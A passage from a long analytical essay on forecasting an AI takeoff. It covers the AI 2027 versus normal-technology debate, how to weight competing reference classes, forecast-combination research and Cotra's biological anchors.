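Alexander calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" and traces it to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He expects this to begin within two to ten years and to overturn most current judgements about what AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he is talking past them, because they expect obstacles outside AI to prevent self-improvement from producing superintelligence. They concede in a footnote that self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan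 (2026) states the condition more openly in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He gives recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of one, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The two teams had already found much common ground. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the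 result would not be normal at all.

They disagree about whether that will happen. Three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in the laboratory alone, because it would need repeated real-world feedback, which limits the pace.

This agreement allows at least one consistent combination. A forecaster can use the normal-technology picture for the years before strong AGI and the AI 2027 picture if strong AGI arrives early, roughly as AI 2027 does. The forecaster still has to estimate how likely that early arrival is.

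### Dividing belief and blending content

Someone unsure which picture is right can divide their belief between them, for example by giving *AI 2027* 20 per cent and *AI as Normal Technology* 80 per cent. This is consistent, and it is what linear averaging does when exactly one of two accounts is true. Blending the pictures' content means building a new picture from parts of both, and those parts may not fit together.

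In the AI 2027 picture, simplified to two claims, strong AGI arrives within ten years and the effects on society are abrupt. In the normal-technology picture, strong AGI does not arrive in that time and the effects are gradual. A forecaster who gives the first picture 20 per cent and the second 80 per cent keeps each pair of claims together. Another forecaster considers the claims separately, gives strong AGI 20 per cent and abrupt effects 20 per cent, and treats them as independent.

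| Strong AGI within ten years | Effects on society | Dividing belief | Judging each claim separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Abrupt | 20% | 4% |
| Yes | Gradual | 0% | 16% |
| No | Abrupt | 0% | 16% |
| No | Gradual | 80% | 64% |

Both forecasters would give the same answer if asked about either claim alone. But the second gives 16 per cent to strong AGI with gradual effects, which both teams have ruled out, and another 16 per cent to abrupt effects without strong AGI, which neither team's account explains. The probability of the scenario that worries the AI 2027 team drops from 20 per cent to 4. Feature-by-feature matching carries this risk whenever a forecaster judges each feature separately and then combines the answers.

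A middle picture can still be sound if it has its own causal explanation. For example, AI might take over most research while a shortage of chips stretches the transformation over fifteen years. A forecaster could add this as a third picture and assign it some probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows that a middle position needs such an explanation, but it doesn't rule one out.

Their charge of inconsistency therefore applies to blending the content of the two pictures, not to dividing belief between them. They also expect any error to be wholesale, which favours dividing belief because it makes a point halfway between the pictures unlikely.

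Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate objection to divided belief. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI risk has no useful reference class or precise model, so any probability is a personal judgement, and such judgements often differ by orders of magnitude. If so, a figure of 20 per cent would be poorly founded but not inconsistent. Alexander answers that they treat nuclear war as a risk with a meaningful probability, although forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. Alexander accepts that AI is the harder case, but sees this as a difference of degree.

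### Combining policies instead of probabilities

Ngo, who questioned Christiano's argument about evolution, also has doubts about combining probabilities. When people hold several clashing worldviews and lack the time or information to merge them, he thinks averaging the worldviews' probabilities before deciding what to do merges them too early. He would work out a policy from each worldview separately, then combine the policies.

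One way to keep both pictures whole is to imagine a parliament where each worldview has a delegate, with votes in proportion to how much the decision-maker trusts that worldview. The delegates spread their votes over the possible policies. Another way is to give each worldview a share of the budget. Ngo thinks half the budget is usually worth much more to a worldview than half the value of the full budget, because its top priorities are funded first.

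In this system, trust in a worldview depends on the quality of its advice, and accurate predictions are only evidence of that quality. An overconfident forecaster may rank the options in the same order as a well-calibrated one, in which case the overconfidence does little harm. Someone who is often wrong may also give valuable advice if they are sometimes right about things that nearly everyone else has missed. However, as Ngo acknowledges, advice is harder to score than predictions. A worldview might offer advice for a dozen situations, only one of which ever arises.

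Ngo also considers the objection that some policies cannot be combined, as when one side wants to turn left and the other right. He expects this to be rare, since real decisions usually offer many options. Narayanan and Kapoor are less hopeful about combining AI policies. Limiting who can obtain powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market, which they consider a serious danger if AI is normal. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects. They conclude that compromise is "unlikely to work" as a general approach to policy, but call it healthy in research funding. This exception fits Ngo's proposal well, because a government can divide a research budget far more easily than it can partly release a model.

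Many other measures need no compromise. Kapoor and colleagues all support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* similarly selects twenty options that perform well in all five of its AI scenarios. Officials can adopt such measures without deciding how likely each scenario is.

### Whether worldviews can be joined piece by piece

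One reader thought Ngo had given up on merging too soon. In the reader's view, a worldview usually consists of a few constraints on how the world works and implies little about everything else. On most questions, at most one worldview leads to a strong prediction, so people can use that prediction and join the worldviews piece by piece.

Ngo agreed that this works for economics and biology, but not for broader outlooks. Environmentalists may know little economics, and free-market liberals may know little ecology, but both are confident that the details will support their own view. On AI safety, Yudkowsky makes few firm predictions about the separate parts of the problem, but he is sure that no realistic combination of them solves it, while Christiano thinks some combination does. Combining claims like these into a single view soon leads to a contradiction.

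The reader replied that people should then keep both claims, admit that one must fail in this case, and say they don't know which. To make progress, the reader argued, they should study why each claim has worked elsewhere, because a forced compromise would only hide the problem. Ngo answered that he also opposed forced compromises, and that his proposal was for people who have to act before resolving the contradiction. The reader accepted that the two of them might largely agree.

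The two pictures of AI make such similar predictions for the next few years that a forecaster can easily combine them. They conflict over what happens once AI can do AI research, and a forecaster who hasn't found the faulty assumption should keep them separate on that question.

### How a 20 per cent belief can govern a decision

Keeping the two pictures separate matters most when they imply different losses. Suppose a government gives an abrupt takeoff a 20 per cent chance. In invented units, an abrupt takeoff would cause a loss of 100 if the government had done nothing and 40 if it had prepared. Preparation costs 5 whatever happens and brings no benefit if takeoff is gradual. The government could also spend in proportion to the probability, paying for a fifth of the preparation and, we assume, getting a fifth of the protection.

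| Choice | Loss if abrupt (20%) | Loss if gradual (80%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| A fifth of the preparation | 89 | 1 | 18.6 |
| Full preparation | 45 | 5 | 13 |

Full preparation is the best choice, although the government thinks it will probably waste the money. This holds for any probability of an abrupt takeoff above about 8 per cent, so officials who put the probability at 10 per cent should make the same choice as those who put it at 50. If a fifth of the preparation gave no protection, as with a half-built warning system, preparing in proportion to the probability would be worse than doing nothing, with an expected loss of 21.

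Alexander makes a similar case using COVID. In March 2020, some people extended the growth curve and expected a pandemic, while others noted that very bad outcomes are rare and saw no need to worry. He argues that the signs already justified preparing, even though something unforeseen might still have stopped the virus. He doesn't think false alarms like the 1910 Halley's Comet scare weaken his argument, because he asks only that people weigh the risk instead of treating uncertainty as safety.

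The result changes if preparation does harm. Suppose the government's plan restricts who can build AI, and the restrictions cause further losses if takeoff is gradual. Once those losses exceed 8.75 units, doing nothing has the lower expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about this kind of case. Here the government does need to know whether its 20 per cent should be 10 or 50.

Dividing resources by weight is sometimes exactly right. Imagine a fixed budget for two programmes, one for each kind of takeoff, where every doubling of a programme's funds prevents the same further loss if its kind of takeoff occurs. If *p* is the probability of an abrupt takeoff, and each doubling prevents a loss of *A* in the abrupt case and *B* in the gradual one, the best share for the abrupt programme is

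*pA* / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*)

When the stakes are equal, a 20 per cent belief gets 20 per cent of the budget. If *A* is ten times *B*, the same belief gets 71 per cent.

The formula also shows the danger of letting estimated losses determine how the budget is split. If supporters of one picture persuade the government that *A* is a thousand times *B*, their programme gets 91 per cent of the budget even if the government gives that picture a probability of 1 per cent. Ngo's fixed shares would hold the programme to 1 per cent unless its delegate could bargain for more. That limit is useful when nobody can check the claimed losses, but if applied strictly, it would also have stopped the government in the first example from paying for preparation that was worth its cost.

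## Whether theory can say what the weights should be

Every way of dividing belief between the analogies needs a number for how much to trust each one. The weight of 0.3 on evolution is only an illustration, and Steinhardt set his weights by judgement. Philosophers have worked on a simpler form of this problem since the nineteenth century, but they have not found a rule for choosing a reference class or combining several, so forecasters have to make up weights.

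### The reference class problem

In 1866 the logician John Venn pointed out that everything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. One of his examples is John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. An insurer estimating Smith's chance of living to sixty-one could look up survival rates for fifty-year-olds, for Englishmen or for tuberculosis patients, and would get a different answer from each class.

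Philosophers usually saw this as a problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is the frequency of an outcome in some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have the same problem. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so its answers depend on how someone divides the possibilities. The logical interpretation treats a probability as how strongly evidence supports a claim, so its answers depend on the evidence chosen. The propensity interpretation treats a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so someone has to decide which details belong to the set-up. Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then they offer no guidance on what to believe. If they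 require beliefs to match known frequencies, the problem comes back.

Hájek answers that all probabilities are conditional. Smith has one chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and both are correct. Similarly, a jump in AI could have a probability of 0.8 given the evolutionary comparison and 0.1 given the technological one, without contradiction. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which probability people should act on.

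### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the standard rule, which is to use the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) illustrates it with a patient, Eric, who has jaundice. If 80 per cent of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, the rule gives Eric an 80 per cent chance of having it, whatever the rate among patients in general. If Eric also has a fever, and nearly all jaundiced patients with a fever have hepatitis, the doctor should switch to that narrower class.

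The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, defends the rule of using the narrowest class by showing that it makes forecasts more accurate. In an invented example, 30 of 100 technologies jumped, and a forecaster who gives each of them a probability of 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.21. Of the 50 technologies that depended on crossing a threshold, 25 jumped, while only 5 of the other 50 did. Giving the two groups probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 lowers the average error to 0.17. Thorn proves that no policy scores better than using the frequency in the narrowest class, if the forecaster must treat cases alike when nothing distinguishes them. This holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning one under which people expect their best score from reporting what they believe.

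The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the exact frequency in every class and makes a prediction about every member. Thorn notes that the result also holds, on average, for a member picked at random. AI takeoff is a single case that nobody picked at random, and it is the only member of its narrowest class.

Reichenbach's requirement of suitable statistics rules out such one-member classes, but "suitable" is hard to define. Bacchus and colleagues imagine someone who knows that between 70 and 80 per cent of birds chirp, and that between 0 and 99 per cent of magpies do. The narrower class is nearly useless for predicting whether a magpie chirps. They also describe a trick class made up of Eric and all the jaundiced patients who do not have hepatitis. It is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients, and almost nobody in it has hepatitis. Philosophers have tried to ban classes like this,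 but their bans also exclude some useful ones.

Thorn suggests a way to estimate the frequency in a narrow class from a wider one. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers. Bill belongs to its ten-person command unit, which contains either two or three of them. Of all the possible ten-person groups in the company that contain two or three non-commissioned officers, 52.6 per cent contain two. His method therefore gives an expected share of 0.526 × 0.2 + 0.474 × 0.3, or about 24.7 per cent, which is close to the company's 25 per cent.

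A forecaster could use this method to estimate the rate of jumps among technologies that improve themselves, treating them as a narrow class within technology. The estimate would be close to the rate for technology as a whole. But the method assumes that the narrow class is a typical group drawn from the wider one, and people who expect a fast takeoff think self-improvement makes these technologies atypical.

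### When neither class contains the other

Reichenbach's rule works when one class contains the other, as the class of jaundiced patients contains those who also have a fever. AI belongs both to the class of technologies and to the class of new forms of intelligence, and neither contains the other. In such cases, Reichenbach thought that nobody could draw a conclusion without data on things in both classes. Doctors can collect such data on the effects of smoking and high cholesterol by studying smokers who have high cholesterol. AI may be the only technology that is also a new form of intelligence, in which case there are no other examples to study.

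Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a well-known puzzle of this kind. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, and so did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 per cent if we go by the whole crowd, 10 per cent by the Scouts and 33 per cent by the Canadians. Roth and Tolbert see no basis for choosing between these figures.

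The numbers in the puzzle are enough to show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. The forecaster gets this answer by using all the counts together, including the total for the crowd. None of the three percentages gives it alone.

Facts about the overlap are rarely so complete. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed in 2001 that in such cases the probability should lie between the two class frequencies. For takeoff this gives a range from 0.1 to 0.8, the same range the forecaster started with.

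Bacchus and colleagues get a single number. They consider every possible world that fits the known facts, treat all of these worlds as equally likely, and find the share of them in which the claim is true. If two classes have frequencies *a* and *b* and share almost no members, then the probability for something that belongs to both is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

With frequencies of 0.8 and 0.7, the formula gives 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90, whereas averaging gives 0.75. The combined figure is higher than either frequency because the formula treats the classes as two independent reasons to expect the outcome. If one frequency is 0.5, the formula returns the other frequency.

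Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* derives the same formula in a way that is easier to picture. Suppose each class has ten members, and eight have the outcome in one class and seven in the other. Taking one member from each class makes 100 possible pairs. In 56 pairs both members have the outcome, in 6 neither does, and in 38 they differ. Something that belongs to both classes can be paired with itself, and it can't both have and lack the outcome, so Thorn discards the 38 mixed pairs. Both members have the outcome in 56 of the remaining 62 pairs, or about 90 per cent. Thorn argues that these matching pairs form a narrower reference class than either original class, so anyone who accepts Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes should use them.

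Thorn adds that the formula does not estimate how often the outcome occurs where the classes overlap. That frequency could be almost anything. For example, two medicines might each cure most patients but kill anyone who takes both.

### The missing base rate

The formula also leaves out how common the outcome is in general. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Fred, who smokes heavily and has high cholesterol. In the example, 9 per cent of heavy smokers and 15 per cent of people with high cholesterol develop heart disease. Fred's classes overlap too much for their theorem to cover him, but applying the formula anyway gives him a 1.7 per cent chance of heart disease. This is far lower than either figure because the formula counts any frequency below one half as evidence against the disease. If only 5 per cent of the whole population develop heart disease, both facts about Fred are evidence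 that he will develop it. Treating them as independent evidence and starting from 5 per cent gives about 25 per cent.

The philosopher John Pollock proposed a version of the formula that includes the base rate, *u*:

*ab*(1 − *u*) / (*ab*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*u*)

The table shows its results for the two classes with frequencies of 0.8 and 0.7.

| Base rate | Combined probability |
|---|---|
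| 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 |

Pollock's formula gives the same answer as the simpler one when the base rate is 0.5, and nearly the same answer as averaging when it is 0.75. Thorn objects that Pollock takes the base rate from the set of all objects, where almost any property is extremely rare. If 1 per cent of all objects have some property, and half the members of each of two classes have it, Pollock's formula gives 0.99 for something that belongs to both classes. This is a good objection to using all objects as the population, but it doesn't show that forecasters can ignore the base rate.

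For takeoff, the simpler formula gives 0.31, the same as the earlier calculation that treated the analogies as independent evidence and started from an even chance of a jump. Starting that calculation from 10 per cent instead gave 0.8. To choose a starting point, a forecaster would need a third reference class, a wider population that includes both technologies and minds, and nobody has statistics on how often jumps occur in it.

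The theorem's other conditions only partly fit takeoff. It requires the overlap between the two classes to be small compared with each class. AI may be the only member of both, but the evolutionary class may contain only AI and the rise of humans, in which case the overlap is half of that class. The theorem also assumes that the frequency in each class is known. The frequency for technology is known roughly, but the 0.8 for evolution is a judgement about a single event.

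### Evolution as a sample of one

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases. If an outcome occurred in *s* of *n* cases, the rule gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will occur in the next case. One jump in one case gives 2/3, or 0.67. Two jumps in twenty cases give 3/22, or 0.14.

The first estimate is much less certain. Laplace's rule initially treats every possible rate of jumps as equally likely. After one jump in one case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true rate is between 0.22 and 0.97. After two jumps in twenty cases, the 90 per cent range is 0.04 to 0.27.

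The class of twenty doesn't deserve more weight just because it has more cases. These ranges describe only how well we know the rate within each class, not whether AI resembles that class. With 20 jumps in 200 technologies, the estimate would be 0.10 and the range would be narrower, but AI would be no more similar to those technologies. If AI belongs with the rise of humans, 0.67 is the better estimate, despite its wide range. The combined probability is 0.61 if evolution gets nine tenths of the weight and 0.19 if it gets one tenth, and Laplace's rule provides no way to choose between these weights.

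Steinhardt's formula for the book forecast separated these two matters, but he had to guess how relevant each class was. Bacchus and colleagues met the same difficulty. If 90 per cent of a sample of birds fly, their method still gives a bird outside the sample only an even chance of flying, because it treats the sample as unrelated to other birds. They also tried a variant that does learn from samples, but it generalises too far. Given that all giraffes are tall, it concludes that almost everything is tall. Someone has to decide how far a fact about giraffes extends to other animals, or a fact about apes to AI.

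The single case is also biased. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that all observers will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rarely this happens, because otherwise they would not exist. They were discussing whether evolution shows that intelligence is easy to produce. Their point applies less directly to jumps, because observers could exist even if intelligence had arisen gradually.

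Selection could still affect what they find. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with ape-like animals. On 10 of them, a small change leads quickly to science and technology. On the other 990, intelligence rises gradually but stops short of science. Every scientist on these planets would find a jump in their species' past and could use Laplace's rule to put the chance of another at 0.67, although jumps occurred on only 1 per cent of the planets. If gradual progress usually led to science, the bias would be much smaller, and our own abrupt past would be better evidence. We cannot tell from one planet's history which of these cases is closer to the truth.

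Shulman and Bostrom thought that other clever animals could partly avoid the problem, because humans could exist whether or not octopuses had become intelligent. But including these animals changes the reference class. If it contains humans, crows, octopuses, elephants and dolphins, one case in five is a jump, so Laplace's rule gives 2/7, or 0.29. A forecaster can therefore more than halve the estimate from evolution without giving any weight to technology.

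### Equal weights and the number of classes

Equal weighting, which seems fair when there is no reason to prefer one class, gives a result that depends on how many classes there are. In the earlier example, splitting technology into ships, aircraft and computers lowered the probability of a jump from 0.45 to 0.275. The formula for independent evidence is even more sensitive to the number of classes. It gives 0.31 for two classes, but if the forecaster counts the three technologies as separate evidence, the probability falls to about 0.005.

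Thorn found a similar problem in his own derivation. Someone could replace his pairs with triples by taking one member from the first class and two from the second, which counts the second class twice. With frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined probability drops from 0.5 to 0.25 without any new evidence. Since the triples form a narrower class than the pairs, the preference for narrow classes seems to favour them. Thorn answers that a still narrower set of triples, in which the last two members are the same, restores the original result. Because someone could then move on to groups of four, and so on, he proposes limiting the size of the groups. He admits that he knows of no direct argument for a limit, but without a limit the same trick would defeat every inference from a frequency to a single case.

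Statistics can show when equal weights are wrong. In another of Thorn's examples, the small, medium and large members of a group are in the ratio 1:8:1. Someone who weights the three sizes equally would give an unknown member a one in three chance of being large. The actual share is one in ten, and using it for every member lowers the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.09. Forecasters can't make this correction for takeoff, because there is no population of takeoffs in which to count how many followed each analogy.

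Bacchus and colleagues admit that their method also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the only colour term is "white", the method gives an unknown object a one in two chance of being white. Replacing "not white" with "red" and "blue" lowers this to one in three. They cite a proof by Halpern and Koller that essentially no interesting method of going beyond strict deduction can avoid this dependence.

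Some answers depend less on the choice of basic terms than others, though. Suppose half of all birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Opus may or may not be one. If the basic terms are "bird" and "flies", Tweety has a 0.5 chance of flying and Opus has a 0.5 chance of being a bird. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", Tweety's chance is still 0.5, but Opus's rises to 2/3. Tweety's stays the same because it is based on a known frequency. The rate of jumps in past technologies also has data behind it, but the weight on technology doesn't, so it can change with the choice of terms, as the answer about Opus does.

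A forecaster can reduce this problem by dividing the weight in stages. If evolution and technology each get half, and ships, aircraft and computers share technology's half, the probability of a jump stays at 0.45. Listing more kinds of technology then doesn't increase technology's total weight, but the method assumes that evolution and technology are the right two groups. Hanson divided history differently, putting the rise of humans in the same class as farming and industry.

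### Correcting two models with outcomes

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem becomes much easier when people make many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two computer models that predict which patients will return within twelve weeks. For any single patient, there may be no way to tell which model is right. But if the models often disagree widely, the hospital can use the disagreements to improve at least one of them.

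A model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for the members is within a small margin, ε, of the share who had the outcome. It is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class on a chosen list, such as patients over seventy, patients with diabetes and patients whose predicted chance from the model was 20 per cent. The classes may overlap, so nobody has to choose one. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2018, showed that a model can always meet this standard, given enough data.

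Two models could pass all these tests and still disagree about many patients. Roth and Tolbert then make a new class of patients on whom the models disagree, such as those for whom the first model's prediction is higher by more than ε. The models' average predictions for this class differ by more than ε, so the true share of patients who returned must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of these averages. That model fails the test for this class, and the hospital can correct it.

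Suppose the two models' average predictions for such a group are 60 and 30 per cent, and 35 per cent of the patients returned. Lowering each of the first model's predictions for the group by 25 points makes its average correct and reduces its mean squared error for the group by 0.25², or 0.0625. Each correction lowers the total error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end. By then the models nearly agree about nearly all patients, and both are at least as accurate as before.

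The amount of data needed depends on how closely the models must agree. Roth and Tolbert consider two models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1. They estimate that it would take about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 known outcomes to be 95 per cent confident that the models will end up within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 per cent of cases. A large hospital system could supply that many outcomes.

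The procedure would work on the two analogies if enough of their predictions had known results. In the earlier example of twenty AI abilities, with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.1 for each, at least one analogy had to be wrong by an average of 0.35 or more. If six of the abilities jumped, a correction would move both forecasts towards 0.3. Twenty results are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but with many more, the two forecasts would become almost the same and the weights would hardly matter.

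Takeoff has no known outcomes, and correcting forecasts about smaller events may not help with it. The guarantee covers new cases only if they come from the same population as the old ones, and Yudkowsky argues that AI research will stop resembling its past once AI does the work. Even within one population, the guarantee in Roth and Tolbert's example lets the models disagree by any amount on 5 per cent of cases. Two forecasters could resolve their disagreements on thousands of questions about AI and still give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 for a jump at takeoff.

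## Whether combined reference classes have forecast well

Even if theory can't supply the weights, a good track record would be a reason to use combined forecasts. Researchers have tested reference classes, structured comparisons and weighted averages on railways, films, conflicts and economic data. Two well-known forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also used several reference points.

### Construction projects

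The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned reference class forecasting into a routine procedure for large construction projects. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7 per cent more than planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 per cent more, and roads 20.4 per cent more. Rail lines attracted about half the expected passengers. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years and were usually too low, which suggests optimism or deliberate understatement rather than poor data.

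*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) shows how to correct a forecast, using the example of a railway that its planners expect to cost £4 billion. Investors who accept a 50 per cent risk of going over budget should add £1.6 billion, or 40 per cent, while those who accept only a 10 per cent risk should add £2.7 billion. This procedure adjusts the planners' own figure by how far similar forecasts have missed. An equivalent for AI would need a record of earlier takeoff forecasts and their errors.

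Flyvbjerg also retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a team he was on that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

All this is strong evidence that planners' own forecasts are biased and that a single relevant class can reveal the bias. There is weaker evidence that corrected forecasts are accurate, because the British government adopted the method only in 2004 and large railways take years to build. Railway planners also have an obvious class to use, so their experience doesn't show how well it works to combine classes that give different forecasts. Flyvbjerg expects the method to help most when a project is new to an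 organisation but uses familiar technology. He warns that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies and that past cases may fail to predict extreme outcomes, and both warnings apply to AI takeoff.

### Films, investments and conflicts

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested something closer to weighting analogies. In a study of private-equity investments, a reference class did better than a few analogies the decision-maker already knew. In a second study, on film revenues, combining reference classes with judgements of similarity gave better forecasts than regression models, which estimate from past data how much each feature of a film adds to its revenue.

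The simplest version of such a method averages past results in proportion to their similarity to the new case. Suppose three earlier films took $40 million, $60 million and $200 million, and a forecaster rates their similarity to a new film at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The forecast is

(0.8 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.1 × 200) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1) = $59 million

The plain average would be $100 million. A studio can find out within months whether its similarity ratings were good and improve them for the next film.

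Part of the benefit probably comes from looking at more than one or two cases. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the head of a major film studio usually based revenue forecasts on one earlier film and had never used more than two. The same article describes a private-equity team that expected an investment to return about 50 per cent, then compared it with others and found that this was more than double the return on the most similar ones. This gave the team a reason to doubt its forecast, but the investment was still running, so nobody could yet tell which figure was right.

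In 2007, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested structured analogies, a procedure in which experts list past cases that resemble the new one, rate how similar each is, and note which outcome each implies. A researcher then derives the forecast, which makes it harder for the experts to steer it towards a conclusion they prefer. On eight conflicts, experts using unaided judgement picked the right outcome 32 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. With structured analogies, 46 per cent of forecasts were right. The figure was 60 per cent for experts who had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though these experts may simply have known more about conflicts.

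The experts still chose the cases, and people tend to choose whatever comes to mind first. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) proposes replacing personal choice with a test when forecasting company sales. For each company, the method selects the group of similar firms that makes the forecast distributions of sales match the actual ones most closely. This only works where there are plenty of past sales figures to test against.

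### Forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions about world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and combined their answers, as Kokotajlo (2019) describes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Its squared-error score was 60 per cent better than the control group's in the first year and 78 per cent better in the second.

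The project gave about an hour of training to randomly selected volunteers, which improved their accuracy in all four years. The training covered comparison classes (another name for reference classes) and several other principles. Trained volunteers also reported which principles they had used in a forecast, and only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. This is encouraging, but the random trial tested the training as a whole, and the correlation could exist because better forecasters are more likely to look for comparison classes.

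In 2019 Kokotajlo concluded that AI forecasters should use outside views far more than they naturally would. Two years later, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, he thought the idea was doing more harm than good. He denies that the tournaments support taking a weighted sum of different methods with weights chosen by intuition. He also denies that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the project with Barbara Mellers, recommends it.

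Kokotajlo is right that the results don't establish the method. Tetlock advises forecasters to start with a comparison class and adjust for the details of the case, and none of the results that Kokotajlo summarised in 2019 compares intuitive weighting of methods with an alternative. But the results don't count against the method either, and Tetlock also tells forecasters to consider many clashing causal explanations and combine what they imply. The project produced its official forecasts by combining the volunteers' probabilities and moving the result closer to 0 or 100 per cent, and these forecasts did at least as well as its best individual forecasters. This supports combining the judgements of many people who have studied a question, which is different from one person combining two analogies.

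The tournament's questions also limit what AI forecasters can learn from it. Most concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10 and 90 per cent. Kokotajlo notes that world events become much harder to predict beyond about two years, and that the tournament offers no direct evidence about forecasts of advanced AI.

### The success of equal weights

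Economists have tested weights more directly. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, finds that a simple average with equal weights often beats more complicated schemes. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that combined forecasts could do well against single models, but that the best-performing weights often depended little or not at all on the data.

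One explanation, from Smith and Wallis (2009), is that estimating the weights introduces errors, which can make the forecast worse by more than better weights would improve it. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The ideal weight on the first is 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.550, which is almost as good. Now suppose a forecaster estimates the weight from past data and typically misses the ideal by 0.1. That adds 2.2 × 0.1², or 0.022, and raises the expected variance to about 0.567, which is worse than the result with equal weights.

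*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) discusses other possible causes. The process that generates the data may change, so weights that worked before stop working, or all the forecasts may be so weak that the ideal weights are nearly equal. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that when two combinations use the same models with different weights, uncertainty in the models can easily obscure the difference the weights make.

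These findings don't justify giving the evolutionary and technological analogies half the weight each. Equal weights do well when the forecasts are about equally accurate, and nobody knows whether forecasts based on these two analogies are. A forecaster would still have to decide which reference classes to include. But the findings do suggest that it isn't worth arguing over whether to give the evolutionary analogy a weight of 0.3 or 0.4.

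Takeoff lacks most of the conditions behind these successes. Planners and economists had many completed cases of the same kind. They could compare forecasts with outcomes and drop methods that failed, and the causes usually changed slowly enough for old cases to remain relevant. Nobody has observed a takeoff, and AI may change how research works during one. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are easier to test, because several years of data now bear on their assumptions. But a forecaster could get the year right and still be wrong about whether AI's abilities would jump.

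### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when developers would be able to afford it.

Nobody knew how much computation was necessary, so Cotra used six estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a brain performs as a person grows up. The highest was all the computation animals performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations, most of it in nematode worms. Three of the others assumed a neural network comparable to the brain, trained on tasks lasting from seconds to years, and one assumed a network as large as the human genome. The estimate for the brain was rough. Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*,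 a 2022 article on the report, that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing may count as one operation.

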